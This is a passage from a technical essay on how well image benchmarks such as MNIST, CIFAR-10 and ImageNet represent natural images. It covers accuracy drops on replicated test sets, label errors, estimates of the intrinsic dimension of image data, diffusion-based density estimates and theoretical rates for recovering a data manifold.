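new accuracy = 1.62 × old accuracy − 65.51%

For a model with 93% accuracy on the old test set, this gives 150.66 − 65.51, or about 85%, on the new one. For a model with 97%, it gives about 91.6%. The first model loses about 8 points and the second about 5.4, so the gap shrinks as models improve. In terms of errors, the same line is new error = 1.62 × old error + 3.5 points. By this formula, even a model with a perfect score on the old images would get about 3.5% of the new ones wrong. The formula holds only for the range tested, from about 80% to 97%. Random guessing would get 10% on either test set, but the formula would give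 it a negative accuracy on the new one.

An 8-point drop in accuracy is large for a test set whose makers tried hard to copy the original. It equals the gain from several years of progress on CIFAR-10.

### Why the scores fell

Chance can't account for it. With 2,000 images, sampling error is only about 1.2 points in either direction.

Results on the new test set are evidence against a more worrying possibility, that the whole field had overfitted the old one. For almost a decade researchers had kept whichever designs scored best on the same 10,000 images, so part of each score might have been luck with those images. If so, the most recent models, which had been tuned the most, should have lost some of their advantage over older models on fresh images. Their advantage grew instead, and the best network's lead over a standard ResNet went from 4 points on the old test set to 8 on the new one.

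In another check, Recht and colleagues moved the official test images into the training set, held out a fifth of the original training images for testing, and retrained three models. They did this five times, and the accuracies stayed within a percentage point of the original scores. So the official test images are not unusually easy for CIFAR-10, and images from anywhere in the original collection are easier for these models than the new test images.

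Near-copies of training images explain only a small part of the 8-point drop on the rebuilt test set. About 800 of the 10,000 official test images (8%) show the same object in the same pose as a training image, apart from changes such as zoom, colour or a small shift. Barz and Denzler (2020), in *Do We Train on Test Data?*, used their own criterion and put the share at 3.3%. Most models get nearly all of these images right. If a model scores 93% overall and 100% on the 8% that are near-copies, its accuracy on the rest is (93 − 8) / 0.92, or 92.4%, so removing the near-copies would lower its score by 0.6 points.

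That leaves some difference between the old images and the new, which Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) had trouble finding when they wrote *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* Nine graduate students labelled the images in each set that were hardest for models to classify, without knowing which set an image came from, and on average did 0.8 points better on the new ones. Recht and colleagues also trained networks to tell old images from new, and the best was right 53.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The networks had only 3,200 images to learn from, which weakens this evidence, but any difference between the sets is clearly subtle.

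Recht and colleagues' leading explanation is that people chose the images slightly differently. One possible source of the difference is that Krizhevsky's students had already gone through these search results and been told to leave out anything doubtful, so doubtful images may have made up a larger share of what remained. They kept their test set small partly to limit this effect.

They also offer a simple model of how slightly harder images could produce a straight line. In the model, every image has a difficulty and every classifier a skill, and the chance of a correct answer is the area under the bell curve to the left of skill minus difficulty. If the new images are all harder by the same amount, every classifier's accuracy falls by the same amount once it is converted into standard deviations on that curve. The VGG network's accuracy fell from 93.0% to 84.9%, or from 1.476 to 1.032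 standard deviations. Subtracting the same 0.444 from the others gives 92.7% for the best network, compared with a measured 93.0%, and 68.1% for AlexNet, compared with a measured 68.9%.

This fits very well for a model with one adjustable number. It also suggests that the slope of 1.62 may not reflect any special resistance to unfamiliar images in the newer networks. When a test gets uniformly harder, good models lose fewer points than weak ones because they have fewer images near the border between right and wrong.

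### How much depends on picking the images

The 2019 paper repeated the experiment for ImageNet, a much larger collection of web photographs in 1,000 classes. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points. The best model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and the ranking of models again hardly changed.

Recht and colleagues also used ImageNet to test directly how much the selection of images matters. ImageNet's makers had shown candidate photographs to workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and kept those that enough workers matched to the label. Recht and colleagues did the same with new photographs from Flickr and recorded each picture's selection frequency, the share of workers who matched it to the label. They built three test sets from this pool. The first matched the selection frequencies of the original ImageNet images, the second used only pictures with a selection frequency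 of at least 70%, and the third used the ten most frequently selected pictures in each class.

Average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on the first set than on the original test set, 3.2 points lower on the second and 2.1 points higher on the third. All three sets contain correctly labelled photographs of the same things from the same website. An evaluator could therefore move a model's score by about 14 points while using only natural pictures.

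Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, argue that much of the drop on the first set is a statistical accident. In their illustration, one pile holds rigged coins that always land heads, and another holds fair coins. Someone flips every coin ten times and picks the fair coins that landed heads each time, about one in a thousand. These coins have the same record as the rigged ones, but they will land heads in about half of their next ten flips.

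Selection frequencies are noisy in the same way, because only about ten workers saw each picture. The Flickr pool contained many more poor pictures than ImageNet, whose makers had already filtered theirs. A Flickr picture selected by seven or eight of ten workers was therefore more likely than an ImageNet picture with the same score to be a worse picture that scored high by chance. In a simple version of their model, with a plausible spread of selection frequencies, a replica that relies on ten workers per picture is a mixture of 71% the intended distribution and 29% the unfiltered pool, and only an infinite number of workers would remove the unfiltered part.

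They tested this by showing each picture in both sets to 40 new workers. The replica's average selection frequency had been slightly higher than the original's in the 2019 measurements (73% against 71%), but it was lower in the new ones (80.7% against 85.2%). After correcting for the bias, Engstrom and colleagues estimate that only 3.6 ± 1.5 points of an 11.7-point drop in accuracy remain unexplained. The slope of the line also fell from 1.13 to 1.01, which leaves little evidence on ImageNet that better models lose less accuracy.

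The correction doesn't carry over directly to CIFAR-10.1, since nobody matched selection frequencies there. A milder form of the bias may still be present, because two people making quick judgements about a weaker pool will accept some weaker pictures. But the objection concerns the cause of the drop more than its importance, because the bias makes the replica's pictures slightly harder to recognise, and the models did get those pictures wrong. The objection does undermine the idea that the drop came from an unexplained failure on equally clear images.

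### The lost MNIST digits

MNIST allows a cleaner test, because its 50,000 missing test digits belonged to the same set as the 10,000 that survived. The NIST originals still exist, so Yadav and Bottou tried to repeat the lost processing steps. They started from the published description, which is only two paragraphs long and gets the number of digits wrong, and from an unusual resizing routine they knew from old software. They then compared their results with the real MNIST training images.

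At first they could match only a few digits, such as the lightest zero in each set. They used the grey pixels along its edges to work out how to adjust the resizing. A matching algorithm could then pair most of the digits by distance, and they checked the worst pairs to find the remaining mistakes. The typical reconstructed image ended up differing from its original by at most one brightness level out of 255 at any pixel, apart from 0.25% of images that were shifted by a whole pixel. They adjusted the program using only training images, then ran it on the rest of the NIST digits to reconstruct the lost test set.

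| Classifier, trained on MNIST | Error on the official 10,000 | Error on the recovered 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 2.95% | 3.19% |
| Support vector machine | 1.47% | 1.80% |
| Network with one hidden layer | 1.61% | 2.02% |
| LeNet-5, a 1990s convolutional network | 0.82% | 1.08% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.41% | 0.51% |
| VGG-11 | 0.37% | 0.53% |
| Best model from an online challenge | 0.24% | 0.32% |

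Every classifier did worse on the recovered digits, but by less than half a percentage point. Many of these differences are individually within the margin of error, but they are unlikely to all go in the same direction by chance. The relative increase in errors was larger, at about a third for LeNet-5 and over 40% for VGG-11. The ranking barely changed. In the table, only ResNet-18 and VGG-11 swap places, and their scores were nearly equal on the original test set.

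Twenty-five years of reusing the test set probably explain part of the increase. Another part may come from the 48 Census employees who wrote half of the official test set, since so few writers could easily be a little neater or messier than their colleagues. The increase is much smaller than on CIFAR-10, where people had to choose new pictures for the second test set. Yadav and Bottou conclude that a shift in the data is far more dangerous than overusing a test set.

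### Signatures and wrong labels

CIFAR-10.1 came from the same pool as CIFAR-10, and a network could barely distinguish the two. Datasets from different sources are much easier to distinguish. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) trained a classifier to identify which of twelve well-known datasets a picture came from. It was right 39% of the time, compared with about 8% for random guessing. They also found that classifiers trained on one dataset tend to do worse on another, even for the same kind of object.

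Bigger and more varied collections have not fixed this. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the guessing game with a modern network and three huge web collections whose makers had aimed for variety. The network identified the correct source for 84.7% of images it had not seen, where random guessing would get 33%. It had evidently learned something general about each collection, since memorising the training images would not have helped.

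This is a problem for Meng and Chen's approximation. If each collection has its own look, a detector that learns CIFAR-10's look may reject an ordinary photograph because it comes from a different collection.

Some of the labels are also wrong. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used a program to flag test images whose labels looked implausible and asked online workers to check them. The workers confirmed 15 errors in the MNIST test set and 54 in the CIFAR-10 test set. Each set has 10,000 images, so these errors hardly affect the score of a classifier that is right 93% of the time. But the best MNIST model in the table above makes only 24 mistakes on the official test set, and up to 15 of those could be correct answers to mislabelled digits. Among the most accurate models, a difference of a few images is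 therefore weak evidence of which one reads digits better.

### Levels and rankings

Classifiers' rankings hold up better than their accuracy levels partly because classifiers are compared on the same images, so anything that makes the test unusually easy or hard affects them all. Yadav and Bottou give an example with 10,000 test images, where the first classifier gets 200 wrong and the second 170. On only 50 images is one classifier right and the other wrong. The first fails on 40 of these and the second on 10. If the two were equally good, the 50 would split about evenly, and the difference between the two counts would have a standard deviation of about 7. The actual difference is 30, which is more than four standard deviations.

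This conclusion would hold even if it were one of 4,545 such comparisons on the same test set. The first classifier's error rate is much less certain. After only 50 experiments on the same images, one could say with 95% confidence only that it lies between 1.5% and 2.5%, a range that includes the second classifier's error rate.

This explains why reuse does little harm to rankings, but it doesn't guarantee that they will stay the same on new images, which could favour one classifier over another. Rankings mostly stayed the same on CIFAR-10.1, ImageNet and the recovered digits, but those were second draws from the same source, and the result may not extend to images from elsewhere. Small differences in accuracy can also grow on new images. According to Recht and colleagues, adding a training technique called Cutout to one network raised its accuracy by 0.12 points on the old CIFAR-10 test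 set and by about 1.5 points on the new one.

So if one classifier clearly beats another on CIFAR-10, it will probably also win on new pictures gathered the same way. But a classifier that is right 93% of the time on CIFAR-10 may be right only 85% of the time on new pictures that people find no harder and a network can hardly tell apart from the originals. Defences seem to show the same drop. When Recht and colleagues tested an adversarially trained network by Mądry and colleagues on unaltered images from the new set, its accuracy lay almost exactly on the same line as the others.

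Many security claims give absolute rates, such as MagNet's limit of 0.1% false alarms. None of these replications measured false alarms, so they don't show how much that rate would change on new images. But the error rates of CIFAR-10 classifiers roughly doubled on new test images that were about as similar to the originals as anyone could make them.

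## Measurements of how many dimensions image data have

Researchers have tried to measure the dimension of image data, although the paper that Meng and Chen cited for the manifold hypothesis measured neither digits nor photographs. The results matter for using MNIST and CIFAR-10 as stand-ins because a finite dataset can indicate which other images are natural only if natural images follow a fairly simple pattern.

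We know the dimension of a few image datasets because a program drew the pictures. *The Data Manifold under the Microscope* (Koulakis and Seibold, 2026) uses one of these, dSprites, to test geometric methods. Each dSprites picture is 64 by 64 pixels and shows a square, an ellipse or a heart, which varies in size, rotation, horizontal position and vertical position. Once the shape is chosen, these four numbers determine all 4,096 pixel values. Nobody has such a list of variables for photographs like those in CIFAR-10, so researchers have to estimate the dimension from samples.

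### Counting neighbours

Suppose points lie evenly along a line, and we count how many are within a distance r of one of them. Doubling r doubles the count. On a flat sheet, it multiplies the count by four, and in a solid block by eight. In general, the count grows as r^d, where d is the dimension of the object the points lie on, regardless of the dimension of the surrounding space.

Images can be treated as points in the same way, with the L2 norm as the distance between them. If a dataset has n images and their density near an image x is f, the number within distance r of x is roughly

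N(r) = n × f × V × r^d

where V is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions. Nobody knows f, but comparing two distances removes it, along with n and V. If the 10th nearest image is at distance 5.0 and the 20th at distance 5.4, then a radius 1.08 times as large holds twice as many images, so 1.08^d = 2 and d is about 9.0. If the 20th image were at distance 5.3 instead, d would be 11.9. A change of 2% in one distance therefore raises the estimate by a third.

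Levina and Bickel's 2004 formula, one of the most widely used, takes into account the distances T₁, T₂, …, T_k from a point to its k nearest neighbours, ordered from nearest to farthest. If the points are evenly spread in d dimensions, each of the k − 1 closer neighbours lies within distance r with probability (r/T_k)^d. In one dimension, many of them will be much closer than the k-th, but in a hundred dimensions nearly all of them will be almost as far away, because most of the volume of a high-dimensional ball is close to its surface.

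The formula picks the value of d that makes the observed distances most likely. Each ratio u = T_i/T_k has probability density d × u^(d−1), so the logarithm of the likelihood of all k − 1 ratios is (k − 1) log d plus (d − 1) times the sum of the log u. Setting the derivative with respect to d to zero gives

d = (k − 1) / [log(T_k/T₁) + log(T_k/T₂) + … + log(T_k/T_{k−1})]

If an image's five nearest neighbours are at distances 6.0, 6.8, 7.3, 7.7 and 8.0 (illustrative numbers), dividing the largest distance by each of the other four and taking natural logarithms gives 0.288, 0.163, 0.092 and 0.038. These add up to 0.580, so the estimated dimension d is 4/0.580, or about 6.9. With only four ratios, the standard error is about half the estimate. Researchers reduce this error by repeating the calculation around every image in the dataset and averaging.

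Averaging doesn't help if the assumptions are wrong. The calculation treats the surface as flat, and the images as evenly spread, within each neighbourhood.

### What the estimators give

Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux (2025), in *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*, compared eight methods on artificial shapes and on real data, including 6,742 MNIST images of the digit 1. The table also includes results for 500 points sampled from a 20-dimensional sphere, where the expected dimension is 20, and for 698 pictures of a sculpted face, where the expected dimension is 3 because only the lighting and two coordinates of the camera's position vary.

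| Method | What it uses | Sphere (20) | Face pictures (3) | MNIST 1s (unknown) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TLE | Distances to and among the neighbours | 13.3 | 4.7 | 7.9 |
| MADA | Distances to two of the neighbours | 12.9 | 5.9 | 8.7 |
| Levina–Bickel | Distances to all k neighbours | 13.5 | 4.3 | 9.0 |
| Wasserstein | How quickly two samples come to match as they grow | 14.7 | 4.1 | 9.5 |
| DanCo | Distances and angles, compared with simulated data | 20.1 | 4.0 | 10.0 |
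| TwoNN | Distances to the two nearest neighbours | 15.9 | 3.5 | 13.0 |
| Local PCA | Directions in which the neighbours spread out | 19.8 | 10.1 | 15.4 |
| CA-PCA | The same, corrected for curvature | 20.7 | 25.7 | 84.7 |

Seven of the eight methods gave between about 8 and 15 dimensions for images of the digit 1. The eighth, CA-PCA, gave 85, although it was among the best methods on artificial shapes and Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux recommend it as one of two default choices. They think it went wrong here because it looks for directions in which neighbouring images vary appreciably, and many tiny variations add up in a space of 784 dimensions. The results for the face pictures support this explanation, since CA-PCA gave 26 dimensions for them when the answer should be 3.

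The DanCo dimension estimates for images come from earlier studies that used a modified version of the method. When Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux ran the original version on real data, its estimates were often close to the number of values in each data point.

The reported range of 8 to 11 for the dimension of images of the digit 1 comes from estimates, so it can't serve as an independent check, unlike the known dimension of the sphere. The methods whose results fall within that range mostly rely on the same distances between neighbours, so they could share an error.

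Pope and colleagues (2021) estimated that ImageNet, a dataset of photographs, has roughly 26 to 43 dimensions, although each picture has many thousands of pixel values. Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues (2024) report in *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* that studies of common image datasets all find dimensions orders of magnitude below the number of pixel values. They count this as explicit evidence for the manifold hypothesis.

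### Why the estimates may be wrong

The sphere column of the table shows the best-known problem with distance-based methods: most underestimate the dimension when it is high. Five of the eight give a 20-dimensional sphere a dimension between 13 and 16. The number of points needed to fill a neighbourhood rises steeply with dimension, so in high dimensions even the nearest neighbours are far away, and the surface between them is curved and unevenly covered.

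*Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) tested the Levina–Bickel and TwoNN methods on 5,000 points from balls of known dimension and found that they underestimated the dimension by drastically more as it rose. Researchers often therefore treat an estimate as a lower bound. Pope and colleagues' result would then mean that ImageNet has at least a few dozen dimensions, which is compatible with the manifold hypothesis but also with several hundred dimensions or more.

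Noise, by contrast, raises the estimates. If every pixel carries a little independent noise, the data vary slightly in every direction, and an estimator that uses very close neighbours measures the noise. Using more distant neighbours avoids this, but then the curvature of the surface distorts the estimate. In the tests by Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux, noise raised the estimates of every method, and increasing the sample from 500 points to 2,000 did not help. For real photographs, the dimension can therefore make an estimate too low while noise makes it too high, and nobody knows how far the two errors cancel.

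The 2026 paper gives a reason to doubt that a dataset with a higher estimate really has more dimensions. A neural network processes an image in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. Nearly all of these layers limit how far apart they can move two nearby points, and such a layer can't raise the dimension of a set, just as folding or squashing a sheet of paper doesn't turn it into a solid block. But the estimated dimension of the layers' outputs typically rises over the early layers before it falls again, so the estimates can't be following the true dimension.

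That result is about the numbers inside networks and doesn't directly test estimates for raw pixels. But the data cannot gain dimensions as they pass through the network, so if the estimate rises from the input to a later layer, the estimate for the images is too low, the estimate for the layer is too high, or both.

The dimension of image data is also hard to define. A computer can store only finitely many different images of a given size, and a finite set of points has dimension zero. The 2026 paper treats the rounded brightness values as approximations to continuous ones, which seems reasonable, but then dimension only makes sense at scales coarser than one brightness level.

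### Separate surfaces for separate classes

A single estimate for a dataset also assumes that all the images lie on one surface, but Brown and colleagues found evidence that each class lies on a separate one. According to the 2026 paper, they found that estimates of dimension differed between classes in several image datasets, so the surfaces probably differ in dimension too. The images in dSprites lie on a separate surface for each shape by construction, since no change of size, position or rotation turns a square into a heart.

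A figure such as 26 to 43 for ImageNet is then an average over many pieces, and it may describe none of them well. Mathematicians usually define the dimension of a union as the highest dimension among its pieces, so an average over images will understate it. The table's estimates of 8 to 15 are for the digit 1, which is little more than a stroke, and not for MNIST as a whole.

The claim that classes differ in dimension seems easier to accept than the claim that they are fully disconnected. A finite sample has gaps everywhere, and we can't tell from it whether a gap is empty in the underlying distribution or just thinly populated. People do write digits halfway between a 4 and a 9. If only one writer in a million produced the shapes that connect two classes, MNIST's 70,000 images would probably include none of them.

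### A direct estimate of the density

Counting neighbours gives only a few numbers per dataset. Estimating the probability density p(x) and examining its shape around individual images is more informative. *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching* (Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli, 2025) does this for ImageNet pictures reduced to 64 by 64 pixels.

Their method starts from the training used for diffusion models. The experimenters take an image x, add random noise with variance t to every pixel to get a noisy image y, and train a network to recover x. The best possible guess is the average of all the clean images that could have led to y, weighted by how likely each one is. It therefore lies in the direction in which images become more probable. An exact formula expresses this:

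slope of log p(y) = (best guess of x − y) / t

A network that removes noise well has therefore learned the slope of the log-density at every noisy image.

The slopes of a density within two separate regions give its shape in each, but without slopes from the gap between them, they don't determine which region is denser. Guth and colleagues built an artificial example in 1,000 dimensions, where the data lie close to two spheres with almost nothing in between. A network trained only on slopes gave the wrong relative densities for the two spheres.

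The solution is to train the network to estimate a second slope, the rate at which the log-density changes as the noise variance t increases. Noise blurs separate regions of high density until they merge, so one can compare their densities by following the slopes up to a high noise level, across to the other region, and back down. At very high noise the data look like one large bell-shaped distribution, whose density is known exactly, and this fixes the overall level. On the artificial example, the combined method recovered the true density. On real pictures, its average score on unseen images was comparable to those of the best existing models.

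### Two networks, one answer

A good average doesn't guarantee that the density of any single image is right. To check this, Guth and colleagues split the training images in half, trained one network on images from each half, and compared the log-densities the two networks gave to the same images. The values were very different with small training sets, but the gap shrank as the sets grew. With 100,000 images each, the values were nearly the same for every image. Images with a high density needed the most training data.

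This is the best evidence so far that a dataset can determine something like p(x). Memorisation alone would hardly explain it, since the two networks had no training images in common. And 100,000 images is a tiny fraction of what worst-case theory would require in a space of this size.

But the two networks could agree and both be wrong, because they have the same design and could share the same error. Guth and colleagues say this bias can be checked directly only when the true density is known, and for photographs it isn't. They take the good average score as a sign that the bias is small, but acknowledge that no theorem guarantees that their training leads to the right density. Both halves of the data also came from ImageNet, so the test shows at most that the networks learned the density of ImageNet pictures, which depends on how the dataset's makers chose them.

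Densities that are nearly the same per dimension can still differ by a large factor over a whole image. Guth and colleagues put the remaining error at about 0.1 decibels per dimension, which is small compared with the typical difference between images of about 10 decibels per dimension. One decibel per dimension is a factor of 10^0.1 for each pixel value, so for a greyscale image with 4,096 pixels, an error of 0.1 decibels per dimension is a factor of about 10^41 in the density of the whole image.

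### How much the density varies

Guth and colleagues used greyscale images for the rest of their analysis. They estimate that there are about 10^5,180 different ImageNet images at this size, out of roughly 10^9,860 that a computer could store. As expected, natural images are a tiny fraction of the possible images.

The images' probability densities varied surprisingly widely. Across 50,000 test images, the highest and lowest differed by 34.4 decibels per dimension, or a factor of about 10^14,000. Pictures of a small object on a blank background, often white, had the highest densities, and pictures full of fine texture had the lowest. Making a picture brighter or darker hardly changed its density, but raising its contrast lowered it.

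A textured picture can turn up in a dataset even if it is 10^14,000 times less probable than another picture, because there are correspondingly more pictures like it. Coin tosses show the same effect. Suppose someone picks one of two coins at random, a fair one or one that lands heads 90% of the time, and tosses it 1,000 times. A typical sequence from the biased coin is about 10^160 times as probable as one from the fair coin, but both kinds turn up equally often because the fair coin has about 10^160 times as many typical sequences.

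Such a wide range is a reason not to use the typical set to define the natural-example set N_t, because the members of a typical set have nearly equal probabilities.

### Why a density threshold does not work

Guth and colleagues report densities that show what a cut-off like Meng and Chen's would do. They also changed the pixel values of some pictures in 1,000 steps, each in a direction that lowered the density. The results looked noisy, and those that started from high-density pictures also had regular geometric patterns.

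| Greyscale picture | Log-density (decibels per dimension) |
|---|---|
| Static, with every pixel random | −1.4 |
| Least probable of eight example photographs | 2.5 |
| Plain grey picture, after the 1,000 steps | 3.0 |
| Most probable example photograph, after the 1,000 steps | 5.6 |
| Average ImageNet test picture | 11.4 |
| Most probable of the eight example photographs | 37.0 |
| Plain grey picture | 47.5 |

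A cut-off at 0 would correctly accept all eight photographs and reject the static. But it would also accept the two pictures that had been altered to make them as improbable as possible, because both have higher densities than the least probable photograph. Raising the cut-off to 6 would exclude them, but also genuine photographs of dense texture. Adding an upper limit would exclude the plain grey picture but not the altered ones, because their densities are low.

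The model's densities for the altered pictures may be inaccurate. Guth and colleagues warn that training doesn't control the estimates for images unlike the training data, so the model may be unreliable for detecting unfamiliar inputs. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use a cut-off, which is meant to catch those inputs.

A perfect model would have a related problem, because in many dimensions density depends mostly on how varied a kind of picture is and only slightly on how common it is. A kind of picture that makes up a share f of the data and spreads over a volume V has density f/V. The volume grows roughly as s^d, where s is the typical spread in each direction and d is the number of dimensions. Suppose one kind of picture is a thousand times rarer than another but varies 1% less in each of 4,096 directions. Its volume is smaller by a factor of 1.01^4096, or about 5 × 10¹⁷, so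 its density is higher by a factor of about 5 × 10¹⁴. A cut-off on density therefore favours kinds of picture that vary little over kinds that are common, although "occurs naturally" was supposed to mean something closer to common.

Guth and colleagues also trained a model on CIFAR-10 and found a similarly lopsided spread of densities. The images with unusually high densities were greyscale, even though greyscale images are atypical of this colour dataset.

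### Dimension around a single image

The same model gives an estimate of dimension for each image separately. When noise with variance t is added to each of the 4,096 pixels, the total squared noise is about 4,096 × t. The best possible denoiser can remove noise that moved the picture away from the plausible ones, but it can't detect noise that turned the picture into another equally plausible one. The squared error that remains, divided by t, is therefore the local dimension, which is the number of directions in which the picture can vary and stay plausible. With t = 0.001, the total squared noise is about 4.1, and if an error of 0.4 remains, the local dimension is 400.

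The estimated dimension of image data should depend on the noise level t, because the noise sets the scale of the measurement. A sheet of paper is similarly two-dimensional at a scale of centimetres, three-dimensional at scales smaller than its thickness, and effectively a zero-dimensional point from a kilometre away. Guth and colleagues found this dependence in images, where the estimated dimension was zero at very high noise and rose to the full 4,096 at very low noise.

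Over a wide range of intermediate noise levels, the dimensions of the example pictures at a single level covered almost the whole range from very few to nearly all 4,096. Pictures with blank backgrounds had low dimensions even at quite low noise levels, while densely textured pictures had nearly full dimension even at fairly high ones.

Part of this comes from the method. The model gives every possible picture some density, so the dimension has to reach 4,096 at the finest scale. Any real denoiser also leaves more error than the best possible one, so the estimates are, if anything, too high. Guth and colleagues note that results below about t = 10⁻⁵ may not mean much because stored pictures have only 256 brightness levels. At that value of t, the noise is about the size of one level.

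That leaves the range from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻², where the noise in each pixel is typically between 1 and 25 levels. Many attacks make changes of this size. For example, Szegedy and colleagues reduced a network's accuracy to zero with an average change of 0.058 per pixel, or about 15 levels. So the disagreement over dimension extends to scales that matter for security.

### Which manifold hypothesis survives

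The number of dimensions seems to differ between classes, between images, and between scales for the same image. This is evidence against the simplest form of the manifold hypothesis, that all natural images lie on one smooth surface with a fixed, small number of dimensions.

Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues list several ways to relax the hypothesis. The dimension may vary from place to place, the surface may have corners or crossings, and the images may lie near the surface rather than exactly on it. With all three changes, the hypothesis fits the measurements much better, but it also assumes much less, because a surface whose dimension can be anything from a handful to nearly 4,096 is not low-dimensional in general. Guth and colleagues add that even their estimates are too high to explain how networks learn from so few images, and they suspect that natural images have some other regularity not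 yet described.

Some of the usual arguments for the hypothesis support only the weaker claim that natural images are rare in the sample space. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues point out that picking pixel values at random, over and over, would never produce a natural image. But a set of images can be rare without being low-dimensional. By Guth and colleagues' estimate, natural images take up the same share of the space as a box that allows each of the 4,096 pixels about 18 of its 256 levels. That box is a vanishingly small part of the space but still has all 4,096 dimensions.

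Another argument is that images can be compressed heavily without people noticing, which is good evidence that a few numbers capture most of what people see in a picture. The stored picture also contains a lot of fine detail that people don't notice, and Guth and colleagues estimate that an exact copy still takes about 4.2 bits per pixel, compared with 8 uncompressed. Researchers studying adversarial examples can't ignore this detail, because attackers hide their changes there.

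The claim that classes lie on separate pieces is also less certain than the claim that their dimensions differ. In Guth and colleagues' model, the probability density of any picture rises as it fades to plain grey, so a path of high-density images connects every pair of pictures through the grey one. This may not contradict Brown and colleagues, since nearly blank pictures can have a high density and still hardly ever occur. But whether two classes count as connected depends on whether connection is judged by density or by which images occur in practice.

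The hypothesis that natural images have few dimensions probably holds much better for MNIST than for CIFAR-10. A handwritten digit is a small object on a blank background, the kind of picture for which Guth and colleagues found the lowest dimensions, and most estimates for the digit 1 are also low. CIFAR-10, by contrast, includes textures such as fur, foliage and water. A defence that relies on the hypothesis could therefore work on MNIST because the digits are simple, and its score there would be poor evidence of how well it works on photographs.

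## What can be proved about learning the distribution from a sample

MNIST can stand in for the full range of handwritten digits only if we can infer from its 70,000 examples roughly where the other digits lie. Mathematicians have worked out how quickly such an estimate can improve with more examples if the manifold hypothesis holds. They have also proved that on some distributions, small changes to the inputs defeat any classifier that makes even a few mistakes, however much data it was trained on.

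### Recovering a surface from points

Suppose natural images lie close to a smooth surface with d dimensions, inside a space of D pixel values, and a program estimates the surface from n images. The Hausdorff distance measures the error. It is the largest distance from any point on either surface to the nearest point on the other. An estimate that is nearly perfect but misses one bump has an error as large as the bump's height. This standard is strict but reasonable for security, because an attacker can look for the bump.

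Surfaces that bend sharply or nearly touch themselves have a small reach and are harder to recover. The reach of a surface is the largest distance r such that every point closer than r to the surface has a single nearest point on it. A sphere's reach is its radius, because the centre is equally close to every point on it. A flat plane has infinite reach.

Genovese, Perone-Pacifico and colleagues (2010), in *Minimax Manifold Estimation*, consider all surfaces whose reach is above some fixed value. They prove that no method can guarantee an expected error that shrinks faster than

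n^(−2/(2+d))

apart from a constant factor, and that one method comes very close to this rate. The number of pixel values D doesn't appear in it. To halve the error, n has to grow by a factor of 2^((2+d)/2), which is 64 for d = 10 and 16,384 for d = 26, the low end of the estimates for ImageNet.

The exponent comes from the difficulty of distinguishing a flat surface from a copy with one smooth bump of height γ. The limit on reach keeps the bump from bending sharply, so it must be about √γ wide in each of the d directions, and only a fraction of about γ^(d/2) of the images fall on it. Each image also has some noise perpendicular to the surface, so only a fraction of about γ of the images on the bump are incompatible with the flat surface. The fraction of all images that reveal the bump is therefore about γ^((d+2)/2). With γ = 0.1, in units where the reach and the noise are both about 1, this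 is roughly one image in a million if d = 10, and one in 10¹⁴ if d = 26.

The method that achieves the best rate is too complicated to use. Genovese and colleagues also give a simple method, but its error shrinks only as n^(−1/D), ignoring a logarithmic factor. For MNIST images, where D = 784, halving that error would take 2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10²³⁶, times as much data.

### Rates and constants

Koulakis and Seibold compared such rates with the errors of fitted models. They used simple shapes such as spheres, along with dSprites and an extended version of COIL-20, a collection of pictures of 20 objects. All of these have one to four known dimensions. They fitted surfaces to growing numbers of points in two ways. The first method lays a flat patch through neighbouring points. The second, which they used only on the pictures, is an autoencoder, a network that compresses each picture into a few numbers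 and rebuilds it.

The errors shrank at a rate closer to n^(−1/d), which appears in a 2018 theorem by Fefferman and other colleagues, than to the rate of Genovese and colleagues. The autoencoder's errors shrank at about n^(−1/d) or more slowly. For the flat patches this was to be expected, since they follow a curved surface less closely than curved patches would. The difference between the two rates is small in four dimensions but becomes enormous if it continues in higher ones:

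| Dimension d | Extra data to halve the error, best possible rate | Extra data to halve the error, n^(−1/d) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 times | 16 times |
| 10 | 64 times | 1,024 times |
| 26 | 16,384 times | 67 million times |
| 43 | 5.9 million times | 8.8 trillion times |

A rate describes how fast the error shrinks, but the size of the error also depends on a constant. Koulakis and Seibold chose the constants after measuring the errors, so that the theoretical curves would enclose the measurements. Their comparison therefore tests the slope of the curves but not their height.

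The true constants depend on properties such as the surface's reach and volume. For dSprites, one can calculate these by drawing the same heart turned by one more degree and seeing how the pixels change. This isn't possible for photographs, because their variables are unknown. Even if we knew them, we would soon have too many pictures to draw, since ten values for each variable give 10,000 pictures with four variables and 10²⁶ with 26. Koulakis and Seibold say their approach is limited to four or five dimensions. So we can't tell whether 60,000 images are enough to locate CIFAR-10's surface, if it has one, to within the size of a typical attack.

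### Where images lie and how common they are

Finding the surface is still easier than finding how probability is spread over it. Li, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *When Scores Learn Geometry*, show this by adding noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value and examining the log-density of the noisy images. When σ is small, the log-density at an image x near the surface is approximately

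−(distance from x to the surface)² / 2σ² + log p(nearest point on the surface) + other terms

where the other terms depend on the noise level, the number of dimensions and the surface's curvature. Take σ = 0.01 and an image at a distance of 0.1 from the surface. The distance contributes −50 to the log-density. If the nearest natural image became twice as common, the second term would rise by only 0.69. At σ = 0.001 the distance contributes −5,000, while the effect of doubling is still 0.69.

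Diffusion models learn the slope of this log-density. Li and colleagues prove that a model can make large errors in the slope and still generate images on the surface, as long as the errors grow more slowly than 1/σ² as σ shrinks. To generate those images in the right proportions, its errors must shrink to zero; otherwise the proportions can be arbitrary. A model trained on CIFAR-10 could therefore generate convincing airplanes but far too many or too few stealth bombers among them, so realistic output is poor evidence that a model has learned p(x).

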